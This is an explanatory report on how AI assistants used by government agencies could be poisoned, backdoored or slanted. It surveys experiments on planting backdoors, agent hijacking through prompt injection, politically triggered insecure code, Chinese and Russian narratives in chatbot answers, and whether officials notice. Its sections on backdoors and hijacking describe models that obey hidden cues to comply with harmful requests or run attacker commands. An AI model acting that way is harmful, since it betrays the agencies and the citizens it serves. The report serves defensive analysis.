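In training, a program gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real word more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A poisoned example goes through the same process as any other. If enough examples pair one kind of request with a particular kind of answer, the model learns the pairing, whether it reflects a fact, a common prejudice or something an attacker wrote.

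Developers train AI models in stages. Pre-training uses a vast amount of text, mostly from the public web. Post-training uses much smaller sets of chosen examples to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. An agency may then fine-tune the assistant on its own material. An attacker could plant examples at any stage, but the access they need and the control they gain vary greatly by stage.

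### Planting text on the public web

Poisoning pre-training data requires no break-in, because anybody can publish text and wait for a developer to collect it. However, the attacker cannot control whether a developer collects the text, whether it survives cleaning, or whether it changes the model. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would reach training data. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found that visitors could add text to 3.4 per cent of them. They simulated the additions without changing any live website, then ran the pages through the cleaning tools of one openly documented training set. The tools removed most of the pages, and would have done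 so without the planted text. Overall, about 0.13 per cent of attempts would end up in the training data.

By this estimate, an outsider would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues think a determined attacker could manage that. They also note that 0.13 per cent of such an archive is about twice Wikipedia's share of the training set they studied. But they did not test websites' own defences against spam, and the leading companies may collect and clean text differently.

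The attacker also cannot target a particular customer. A foreign service that wanted to influence one benefits office's assistant would have to change a model that millions of other people use, giving them many chances to notice.

### Where an agency's own examples come from

Fine-tuning data is much harder to reach, but whoever can alter it knows which model it will affect. Suppose a benefits agency wants a model that drafts letters in its house style and sorts claims the way experienced staff do. It has to collect examples of good work, which could come from several places.

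| Source | What it supplies | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Past letters and case files | Examples of how staff handled real cases | The staff who wrote them, anyone with permission to edit the records, or an intruder using a stolen login |
| Contractor labelling | Judgements about which category a claim belongs in, or which of two answers is better | The contractor's workers and subcontractors, or anyone who breaks into the contractor |
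| User ratings | Signs of which answers people liked | Anyone who can use the tool |
| Text from another AI model | Extra practice examples | Whoever trained that model or tampered with it |

After the theft of American personnel records, Krebs relayed the question of whether the intruders could have changed anything. The same question applies to the case files. If an agency trained a model on altered records, correcting the records later would not correct the model.

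People outside the agency who label data can shape what the model learns. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny for data that a developer buys. They also think AI companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text, because the companies expect attackers to come from outside. That is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

Attackers generally need inside access to poison training data, but user ratings are an exception. If a supplier trains on ratings from a public chatbot, anyone could push the model in a chosen direction by rating slanted answers highly. Only staff could do this with an internal chatbot.

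An agency can damage its own model by training it on old letters, which may apply rules that parliament has since changed or reflect the habits of one unusually strict office. The result can look much like sabotage, which would make a real attack harder to recognise.

Many office assistants run the supplier's general model and look up the agency's documents without fine-tuning on them. That leaves no fine-tuning set to poison, though the agency still depends on the supplier's training data.

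### How little poison it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, rather than a fixed share of the training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning as a share, often 0.1 per cent, which made large models look fairly safe because 0.1 per cent of an enormous training set is more text than most attackers could plant.

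The team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These planted a crude backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared, though it otherwise wrote normally.

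The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about one in every 620,000 tokens of training text. The team found the same pattern in smaller experiments with a second backdoor, which made an existing model switch from English to German.

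The fine-tuning results are more directly relevant to agencies. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, planting a backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests when a cue was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made very little difference. Without the cue, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data. So adding thousands of clean letters to an agency's training set is unlikely to prevent a few poisoned ones from planting a backdoor.

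It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, though, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned data. A model with 13 billion parameters is also far smaller than the models behind the leading commercial assistants.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, had already looked at larger models, though only at the fine-tuning stage. They took 24 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2 per cent were poisoned. That is at most 100 bad examples. They ran three tests:

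- In the first, the poisoned examples answered harmful questions that a model should refuse.
- In the second, they gave hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, imitating a partisan television commentator.
- In the third, they taught the model to write insecure code only when a cue appeared.

Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, the link with size was statistically significant for the harmful answers and the political slant, but not for the insecure code. In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger versions learned less of the bad behaviour, possibly because the smallest was unusually easy to corrupt. Without Gemma 2, the link was significant or close to it in all three tests.

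Bowen and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models through the company's public fine-tuning service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored near the top of the researchers' scale for the political slant. Most of the models did not learn the insecure-code backdoor, although GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree. OpenAI's checks caught and disabled some of the corrupted models, so a supplier can stop some of these attacks after training.

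Bowen and colleagues based their second test on a scenario in which a company trains a model to edit news and accidentally collects too many articles from one side. A ministry that fine-tunes a briefing tool on its own past papers could make the same mistake.

Filtering training data does not always catch poisoned examples.

### Whether the poison survives later training

A supplier normally puts a model through several rounds of training after pre-training, so a backdoor matters to an agency only if it survives them. Souly and colleagues acknowledged that they did not test this with realistic post-training. In their German-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied for reasons they could not determine. Three experiments in 2026 tested survival more closely, and their results conflict.

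Graf and colleagues poisoned the pre-training data of small models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, to make them favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Most of the effect faded after ordinary instruction tuning. In the largest model, at the highest dose of poisoned data, the favoured company won 71.5 per cent of comparisons before instruction tuning and 54.0 per cent after it, compared with 52.5 and 51.3 per cent in a clean model. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

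Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned fine-tuning data for four models of between 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Altering 2 per cent of the examples that teach refusal, or about 90 examples, made the models obey harmful requests more than 90 per cent of the time when a cue was present. Clean training on human preferences, which normally comes next, reduced this almost to zero. But the backdoor remained dormant, and it came back strongly when the researchers also poisoned the preference data, with an amount that often had little effect by itself. Checking each stage separately would therefore falsely reassure a supplier, especially one that buys the data for different stages from different companies.

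The most worrying result is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), for which Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch on data that was 0.1 per cent poison, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. All of the later training was clean, but the backdoor still made the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing when a cue appeared.

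The backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. With the more effective of two kinds of cue, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test requests. The figure was 51.9 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1 per cent for the 600-million-parameter one. With the other kind of cue, it was only 10.5 per cent for the largest agent. Without a cue, the agents almost never ran the command, and they did their ordinary work as well as clean agents.

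That was a large amount of poisoned data, since 0.1 per cent of that training set is about 100 million tokens. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents and used the weaker cue, the agent ran the command on 1.4 per cent of requests. They had the budget for only one training run at that level.

The results may differ because later training mostly wears away the behaviour that it exercises. Sanderson's preference data trained the models to refuse harmful requests, which the backdoor had stopped them from doing, whereas much of Hu's later training taught the agents to use a computer and did not involve the planted association. This does not explain why the preference for Boeing faded, since instruction tuning had nothing to do with aircraft. Models may learn a preference for a company less strongly than a fixed command. Nobody has shown which pattern holds for models of the size that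 agencies buy.

A supplier's training on clean data can weaken poison introduced earlier, but the agency's own fine-tuning usually comes last, so no later training weakens any poison in the agency's examples.

### Which threats rest on experiment

Banerjee and Aarne divide an attacker's possible aims into sabotage, which makes a model less capable or less reliable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion takes three forms: ideological bias, backdoors and "secret loyalties". A model with a secret loyalty would scheme for the attacker in many situations, without needing a cue.

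The evidence for degraded models is limited. In the closest experiment, Souly's, the model produced gibberish only when a cue appeared, so the damage was otherwise hidden. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary performance tests to expose a model that has become generally worse. They are probably right, but a model that had become slightly worse at sorting one agency's claims might pass every standard test.

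The evidence for ideological bias is much stronger. Bowen's second test produced it with a small number of examples, and a study in *Nature* suggests that states already influence commercial models without any covert operation. The study, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* by Waight, Yang and colleagues, found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in a large open training set that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. These made up 1.64 per cent of the set's Chinese documents, and the share reached 24 per cent among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The team then gave an open model extra training on state-coordinated media. With as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time.

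Waight and colleagues also tested commercial models by asking the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Human raters, who did not know which answer came from which language, found the Chinese version more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. The team could not inspect those companies' training data, so the evidence linking the answers to that data is indirect. They also compared 37 countries and found a similar pattern where the press is less free, but this is only a correlation.

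This is state influence on training data, but not the poisoning of a government's model. Beijing publishes the material openly, largely for its own citizens, and would do so even if language models did not exist. The effect would probably be smaller for an English-speaking ministry, because the study found the largest spillover in languages with writing systems similar to Chinese. It might be larger for a diplomat who uses an assistant to summarise Chinese sources.

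Banerjee and Aarne consider ideological bias the least worrying kind of subversion, because testers can expose it by repeatedly asking a model the same political questions. That works for a broad slant, but a narrow one, such as a slant on a single fishing dispute, could last a long time because testers would have to think to ask about it. They also concede that removing a bias is harder than finding it, and that people disagree about what a neutral answer is.

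Backdoors have the strongest experimental evidence. Souly, Bowen, Sanderson and Hu all planted them, in models from several developers. Some of Banerjee and Aarne's examples go beyond these results, such as a coding assistant that infers from its surroundings that it is handling US government software and then adds subtle flaws. The agents in Hu's experiments only repeated a fixed command, and Hu and colleagues say they did not show that an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to the situation.

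Secret loyalties are mostly a predicted threat. Banerjee and Aarne say that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme on someone else's behalf, but may gain them in the near future. However, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first laboratory models with a narrow version of such a loyalty.

Banerjee and Aarne also rank potential attackers, putting nation-states first, ahead of insiders and terrorist groups. They think ordinary criminals have little to gain. The ranking is a judgement based on motives, resources and past operations such as Stuxnet. They open with a fictional story in which Chinese operatives poison a popular coding assistant in 2028.

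### The DeepSeek R1 incident

Banerjee and Aarne also write that attacks on AI integrity are "already happening in the wild". As an example, they say an individual "successfully backdoored" DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories. The original claim should be treated with more caution.

It comes from *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a post on the website of 0DIN, which pays people for reporting flaws in AI models. Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a well-known "jailbreaker", someone who finds and publishes ways to make models ignore their safety rules. His public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, held jailbreaks for more than 25 models. According to the post, a request that mentioned his work was enough to make DeepSeek's R1 drop its restrictions, even without internet access. Figueroa concluded that DeepSeek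 must have trained the model on the repository.

That may well be true. Developers collect public code, and if a model responds to a jailbreaker's name, the name presumably appeared somewhere in its training data. But the post infers the cause from the model's behaviour. It includes no training data from DeepSeek and no comparison with a version of the model trained without the repository. R1 was also easy to jailbreak in general. Researchers at Cisco reported that winter that it had failed to block any of the 50 harmful prompts they tried. It might have complied with a request like this even if its training data had mentioned Pliny only in news stories and social media posts.

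Pliny had published the jailbreaks openly for people to use on existing models, so it is also doubtful that Pliny intended to poison new ones. Figueroa described the result as a real-world case of poisoning, and recalled that another AI enthusiast, Dominick Romano, had predicted in July 2024 that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models. The prediction came true, but this does not show how the text got into the model.

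At about the same time, Pliny made a similar claim about Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and said the trick used the model's search tool. Some observers mistook this for poisoning, which can look almost the same from the outside, though Pliny had not called it that. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classed it as indirect prompt injection, because the model found the text while it was answering.

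The R1 claim involved no state, no government system and no known victim. If Figueroa is right, it shows that text an individual posts publicly can influence a commercial model. It is much weaker evidence that a foreign service could plant a specific behaviour in a specific agency's assistant.

### From the laboratory to a government office

The researchers in these experiments had advantages that a spy would lack. They put the poison directly into the training data, knew that all of it had arrived, and could measure the result and try again. A spy working through the public web would learn whether the poison had worked only after the developer released a model, perhaps many months later. The spy would then have to get the cue to the model inside an office. Hu and colleagues showed, though only in their own small models, that a cue can arise in ordinary work, which would make this step easier.

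Agencies also change models. When the State Department replaced Claude with GPT-4.1 in StateChat, the switch would have removed any backdoor in the old model, even if nobody had looked for one. A caseworker may also correct a poisoned draft, but she would not get that chance with an assistant that acts by itself, as Hu's agents did.

Poisoning is of little use for espionage, because an attacker who can alter an agency's fine-tuning examples can probably read and copy them too. It makes more sense for an attacker who wants to change decisions. An altered case file affects one claimant, but a model fine-tuned on a few dozen altered files could handle thousands of later claims in the same way, even after the insider who altered them has left. No published experiment has tested this on a realistic set of government records.

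The experiments may also understate what a state could do. Academic teams keep their models small because they have limited money for computing. A foreign intelligence service could recruit an employee at an AI company or a labelling contractor and keep that person in place for years, much as "Jia Tan" spent more than two years gaining control of XZ Utils.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state poisoning a government's AI model. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and gives four main cases. In 2016, members of the public taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages. In two other cases, researchers tested what was possible, one using Wikipedia and image collections and the other the dosing of the blood thinner warfarin.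 The fourth, the Russian-linked Pravda network, is the only one that involves a state, and it spreads planted content on the open web. None of the four is a poisoned government model, and Banerjee and Aarne do not name one either.

This is less reassuring than it would be for theft. Stolen files sometimes turn up for sale, and an intruder leaves traces in logs. A poisoned model may leave neither sign, and the tests for hidden backdoors are still immature. An agency that found a backdoor might also have good reasons not to announce it, since the attacker would then learn which cue no longer worked.

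## Manipulated outputs and whether reviewers notice

A backdoor stays hidden until its cue appears, whereas a steady slant affects a model's ordinary answers, so in principle anyone can see it. Reviewers may still miss it because any single slanted answer can pass for a reasonable choice about what to include.

### How a small slant could matter

Suppose a transport ministry receives 4,000 replies to a consultation about a new port, and an assistant condenses them into two pages for the minister. A summary that short has to leave out almost everything. If the assistant regularly leaves out replies from people asking who owns the building contractor, every sentence in the summary can still be true, and an official who checks it against the replies it cites will find no mistake. To notice the omission, she would have to read the replies it doesn't cite, and the ministry uses the assistant so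 that officials don't have to do that.

A manipulated ranking is just as hard to detect from a single file. An assistant that sorts grant applications might rank those from one region slightly lower than they deserve. Only applicants near the cut-off would lose funding as a result, and each of their applications would have some weakness that seemed to explain its rank. Someone would have to add up the results for the whole region to notice the bias.

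A manipulated coding assistant would leave a few more security holes than usual. Programmers expect AI-written code to contain flaws, so an assistant that left a hole in one program in four instead of one in five would seem slightly unreliable rather than sabotaged.

These effects could build up. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a compromised tool used daily across several departments could shape what institutions know and how they make decisions. A manipulated summary might go into a briefing, the briefing might go into the files, and a year later the assistant might retrieve it for someone else.

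Still, a foreign state has nothing to gain from manipulating most office work, and a minister deciding on a port will also hear from the port's opponents, the treasury and the newspapers. A bias small enough to escape notice will usually be too small to change a decision. Such biases matter most when a decision is close, or when one tool makes thousands of decisions.

Tests can show that a model is biased but rarely why, because several causes produce the same answers. Somebody may have poisoned the training data, the developer may have followed its own government's censorship rules, or the web may have few good sources on the subject.

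### Slightly less safe code

The closest measurement of unsafe code is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company's researchers gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 coding tasks and added a phrase, irrelevant to the task, about who the code was for. The phrase might name a type of customer, such as a bank or a healthcare provider, and a place or group, such as Taiwan or Uyghurs. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the phrase, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested. A second language model graded the code, and it was 91 per cent accurate at spotting vulnerable code in a sample of 85 answers that a person also graded.

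R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time with no phrase added, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the phrase described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike rounds this 43 per cent relative increase up to "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly worse. Another phrase described the customer as a government organisation, but CrowdStrike does not single it out as making a difference.

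The Tibet figure is less reliable than it looks. Each version produced 250 answers (50 tasks run five times), so 27.2 per cent is 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the baseline. A gap that size can arise by chance, and a team that tests 121 versions should expect a few to stand out. The overall pattern is more persuasive than any single figure, because the bad results clustered around subjects that Beijing treats as sensitive.

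R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. Sometimes it produced a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined. CrowdStrike ran the model itself, without the filters of DeepSeek's app, so this behaviour must come from training.

None of this shows that anybody meant to sabotage code. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to explain the results, but its preferred guess is that they are a side effect of training. A Chinese regulation requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training a model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that association may then have affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment.

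An agency would have to repair the same holes whichever explanation was right, but the victims would differ. A side effect of censorship would appear wherever the sensitive subjects did and would mostly hurt customers such as exile groups, while a saboteur would choose which customers to harm.

### Official Chinese narratives

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

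A rate four times higher can still be low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, answers from one of the models, V3.1, matched misleading party talking points 5 per cent of the time in English and 12 per cent in Chinese. An English-speaking office would have seen such talking points in about one answer in 20, and only on questions that CAISI had chosen to elicit them.

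CAISI's announcement is hardly neutral. The president's AI plan ordered the tests, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, declares in the announcement that "American AI dominates". But other groups have found the same thing, so there is little doubt about the direction of the result.

The intent is clearer here than with the insecure code, because China openly requires its AI services to respect the party's positions. But Beijing wrote that rule for services offered to the Chinese public. A DeepSeek model that repeats the official line to a foreign civil servant probably does so because of this domestic rule, and CAISI presented no evidence that anyone had aimed the model at foreign governments.

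In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures can't be compared with the September ones because CAISI had since enlarged its set of questions. In May 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost but published no censorship results. The official American figures on slant are therefore for models from 2025.

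Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to much newer Chinese, American and other models for Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. The Chinese models gave more pro-Beijing answers, but some readily criticised the Chinese government, and some American models occasionally repeated its line. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, consistent with Waight and colleagues' findings in *Nature*. The gap between the two languages was much wider in the Chinese models.

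Several of his other results are relevant to office work. In some routine tasks, models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. An official who asks for a map or a table of countries isn't thinking about Taiwan and may well not check for such terms. He also found that "decision models", which give quick structured answers for sorting and classifying, assigned high probabilities to some of Beijing's positions. But Chinese models typically leaned less toward Beijing's positions as coding agents than as chatbots.

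Ozerov scored an answer as pro-China partly by whether it described the Chinese government favourably "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Somebody with another outlook would put the neutral point elsewhere, so his scores are better for comparing models than for measuring how biased any one of them is.

Ozerov's results also weaken Banerjee and Aarne's argument that testing would expose ideological bias. The lean he measured changed with the language of the question, the country where the model had been told it was working, and whether it had to answer yes or no. Models forced to answer yes or no also reasoned much more often about what response the tester expected. An agency that tested a model with an English questionnaire might find no lean, then find one in its embassy's Chinese-language work.

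*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for ten Western ones. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, attributed most of the difference to refusals. Ozerov found that recent Chinese models, apart from DeepSeek's, rarely refuse and often endorse the official position instead. The two may have measured different things, since NewsGuard tested finished chatbots, which can carry extra filters, and counted a refusal as a failure. The distinction matters to an office because staff will notice a refusal but may copy an endorsement straight into a draft.

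### Agents that obey strangers

In the same September 2025 tests, CAISI measured how easily an outsider could take over an AI agent, a tool that can take actions, through a form of prompt injection it calls agent hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

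A model that follows instructions from strangers would serve any government that emailed it. DeepSeek most likely put less work into security. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. That looks like neglect, because a weakness anyone can exploit would be an odd way to build a covert weapon.

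### Russian claims in chatbot answers

The argument over Russia is about intent. Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has very few readers. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots, tested on 15 false stories, repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. According to The Decoder, the chatbots debunked the claims in 48 per cent of answers and were inconclusive in 18 per cent.

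NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately infiltrating AI tools. As evidence of intent, it cited John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow and had told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is decent evidence that some people in Moscow want to influence chatbots, but it does not show that the network's articles caused the answers NewsGuard collected.

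*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, is a rebuttal to NewsGuard. It argues that NewsGuard did not release its full set of questions, relied on obscure ones, and counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. For their own test, on 22 April 2025, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) backed a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited Pravda sites. Only four of those 34 used the site to support a falsehood, though about a third treated it as one side of conflicting reports.

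They attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for one finds whatever is there. The Pravda citations came almost entirely from narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. If Russia had successfully "groomed" the models, the team would have expected Pravda to turn up across all kinds of questions.

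They acknowledge that their test was small. It covered a single day, and they could not rule out that somebody was deliberately filling particular voids. They thought this unlikely because the Pravda sites mostly republish and translate all kinds of pro-Kremlin material rather than concentrating on neglected subjects. Sadeghi accepts part of the distinction. In a June 2025 Lawfare article, she attributed some chatbot failures to false stories that had spread widely and others to direct attempts to corrupt AI systems.

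Newer tests show how much the results depend on the questions asked. The think tank Demos examined AI answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard on claims from Russia, China and Iran. GDI, a group that studies disinformation, deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

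| Test | Questions | Answers that repeated or backed the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories, ten chatbots | 33 per cent |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, four chatbots | 5 per cent |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outfit, five models, 3,000 answers | About one in six |
| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 false stories, six chatbots | About a quarter failed or gave a muddled answer |
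| GDI, October 2026 | Data voids, two models, 128 answers each | 70 and 71 per cent |

The last row needs some care, because an answer can repeat a claim without presenting it as true. In GDI's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral Large did so in 48 per cent. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, Mistral gave four different kinds of answer, ranging from a denial that there was any evidence to an unqualified yes. Two officials who asked the same question could therefore get opposite answers.

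NPR found that chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines, whose first page of results sometimes contained nothing relevant except the false story. An official who switched from web search to a chatbot would probably have been misled slightly less often.

No one in this dispute tested a government tool. Many office assistants search only the agency's own documents, so the quality of web content matters less for them. Where an assistant does search the web, data voids may matter more to officials than to the public, because officials ask about narrower subjects than who is winning the war. A desk officer might ask about a village, a minor supplier or a provincial governor, and the only detailed page may well come from a government with an interest in the answer. A state can benefit from such a void without having planned anything.

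Blocking known propaganda sites may do less than hoped to keep false claims out of AI answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, matching sites appeared in the search results for one of 34 answers, down from 30. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few answers.

### Would an official catch it?

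Reviewers have the best chance with code, because a competent programmer can find a security hole without knowing that the assistant writes too many of them. Detecting the slant itself is harder, since by the usual statistical standards someone would need roughly 400 programs of each kind to reliably tell CrowdStrike's 19 per cent rate from its 27 per cent rate. With a summary, the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

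Researchers have long studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. Selective adherence is the tendency to accept advice mainly when it suits what one already believes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both in three Dutch survey experiments published in 2023. The first two had 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some thought an algorithm had made the prediction, and others thought a human expert had.

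People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments. This is better for officials' independence than many had expected, though people who trust an algorithm as much as an expert may still trust it a great deal. In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a low prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not do this, and the researchers suspected that they were on guard after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits.

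In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the advice did not affect their trust. Officers who resist surprising advice can correct a faulty system, but reviewers would be least likely to resist output slanted toward what their office already believes.

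Training or selection may help people catch bad AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy trials, where people had a fair chance to see the mistake, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60 per cent lower. Participants' general beliefs about AI did not predict who would be fooled. The experiment doesn't show whether the academy teaches this caution or admits people who already have it. Its decision aid also gave a recommendation on a narrow task, which is easier to question than a page of fluent prose.

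The most relevant chatbot trial involved public benefits caseworkers. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) briefly reports that an accurate chatbot helps them answer factual questions. That finding doesn't cover the harder case, where the chatbot is wrong and the caseworker has to notice.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors diagnostic advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, while the doctors who got sound advice scored 85 per cent. The group was small and the errors were outright mistakes, but the doctors were trained professionals who knew that AI can be wrong and were free to ignore the advice.

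People seem to miss political slant at least as easily. Jillian Fisher and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) had 299 Americans talk to a version of ChatGPT with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, each participant played a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants shifted towards the model's politics, including those from the opposite party. Participants who knew more about AI shifted somewhat less.

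Cornell researchers led by Sterling Williams-Ceci tested something closer to everyday drafting. In two experiments with about 2,500 people, a writing assistant offered slanted suggestions while participants wrote about social issues. Participants' stated views shifted in the direction of the slant, which most of them did not notice. Warning them before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, which suggests that an on-screen notice may not be enough. However, the participants were members of the public writing short pieces with nothing at stake, and a civil servant who has to defend a paper to her director has more reason to be careful.

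The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some support to that hope, since it finds that automation bias varies with the task, the tool's design and how accountable people are for the result. But it also cites research showing that early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later. This is a risk with hosted models, because staff may come to trust an assistant during a good first month and keep trusting it after the supplier has changed the model.

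Evidence from real government offices is scarce. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, used freedom-of-information requests and small tests of models. One ministry answered that its digital minister did not use chatbots in that role. The OECD thinks civil servants who develop policy with AI may come to defer to it, and wants more research. No published experiment appears to have given working officials a subtly slanted assistant for some weeks and counted how many noticed.

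### The dispute over keeping a human in the loop

In aviation, medical and military studies, people skipped independent checks especially often under heavy mental load, according to a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) draws on that review and also argues, without measuring it, that chatbots' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. The Dutch police results are slight evidence against this, and the effect of workload has much more research behind it.

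Government offices have been losing staff while they add AI. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). After the cuts, he said, "we just don't have the resources anymore", so agencies would have to let the tools do the work "and then report back to us".

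His conditions were that agents have "minimal privileges, minimal role" and run without a person only in an agency that had a very good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and had a strong buffer zone between its systems and the outside world. He said his department had such a zone and could monitor its networks and tools continuously. He also wanted national rules on AI, and named China and Russia among the actors they should protect against.

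Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, took the other side. He favoured keeping people in the loop and said that anyone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. He also thought that AI could make long-trusted defences meaningless.

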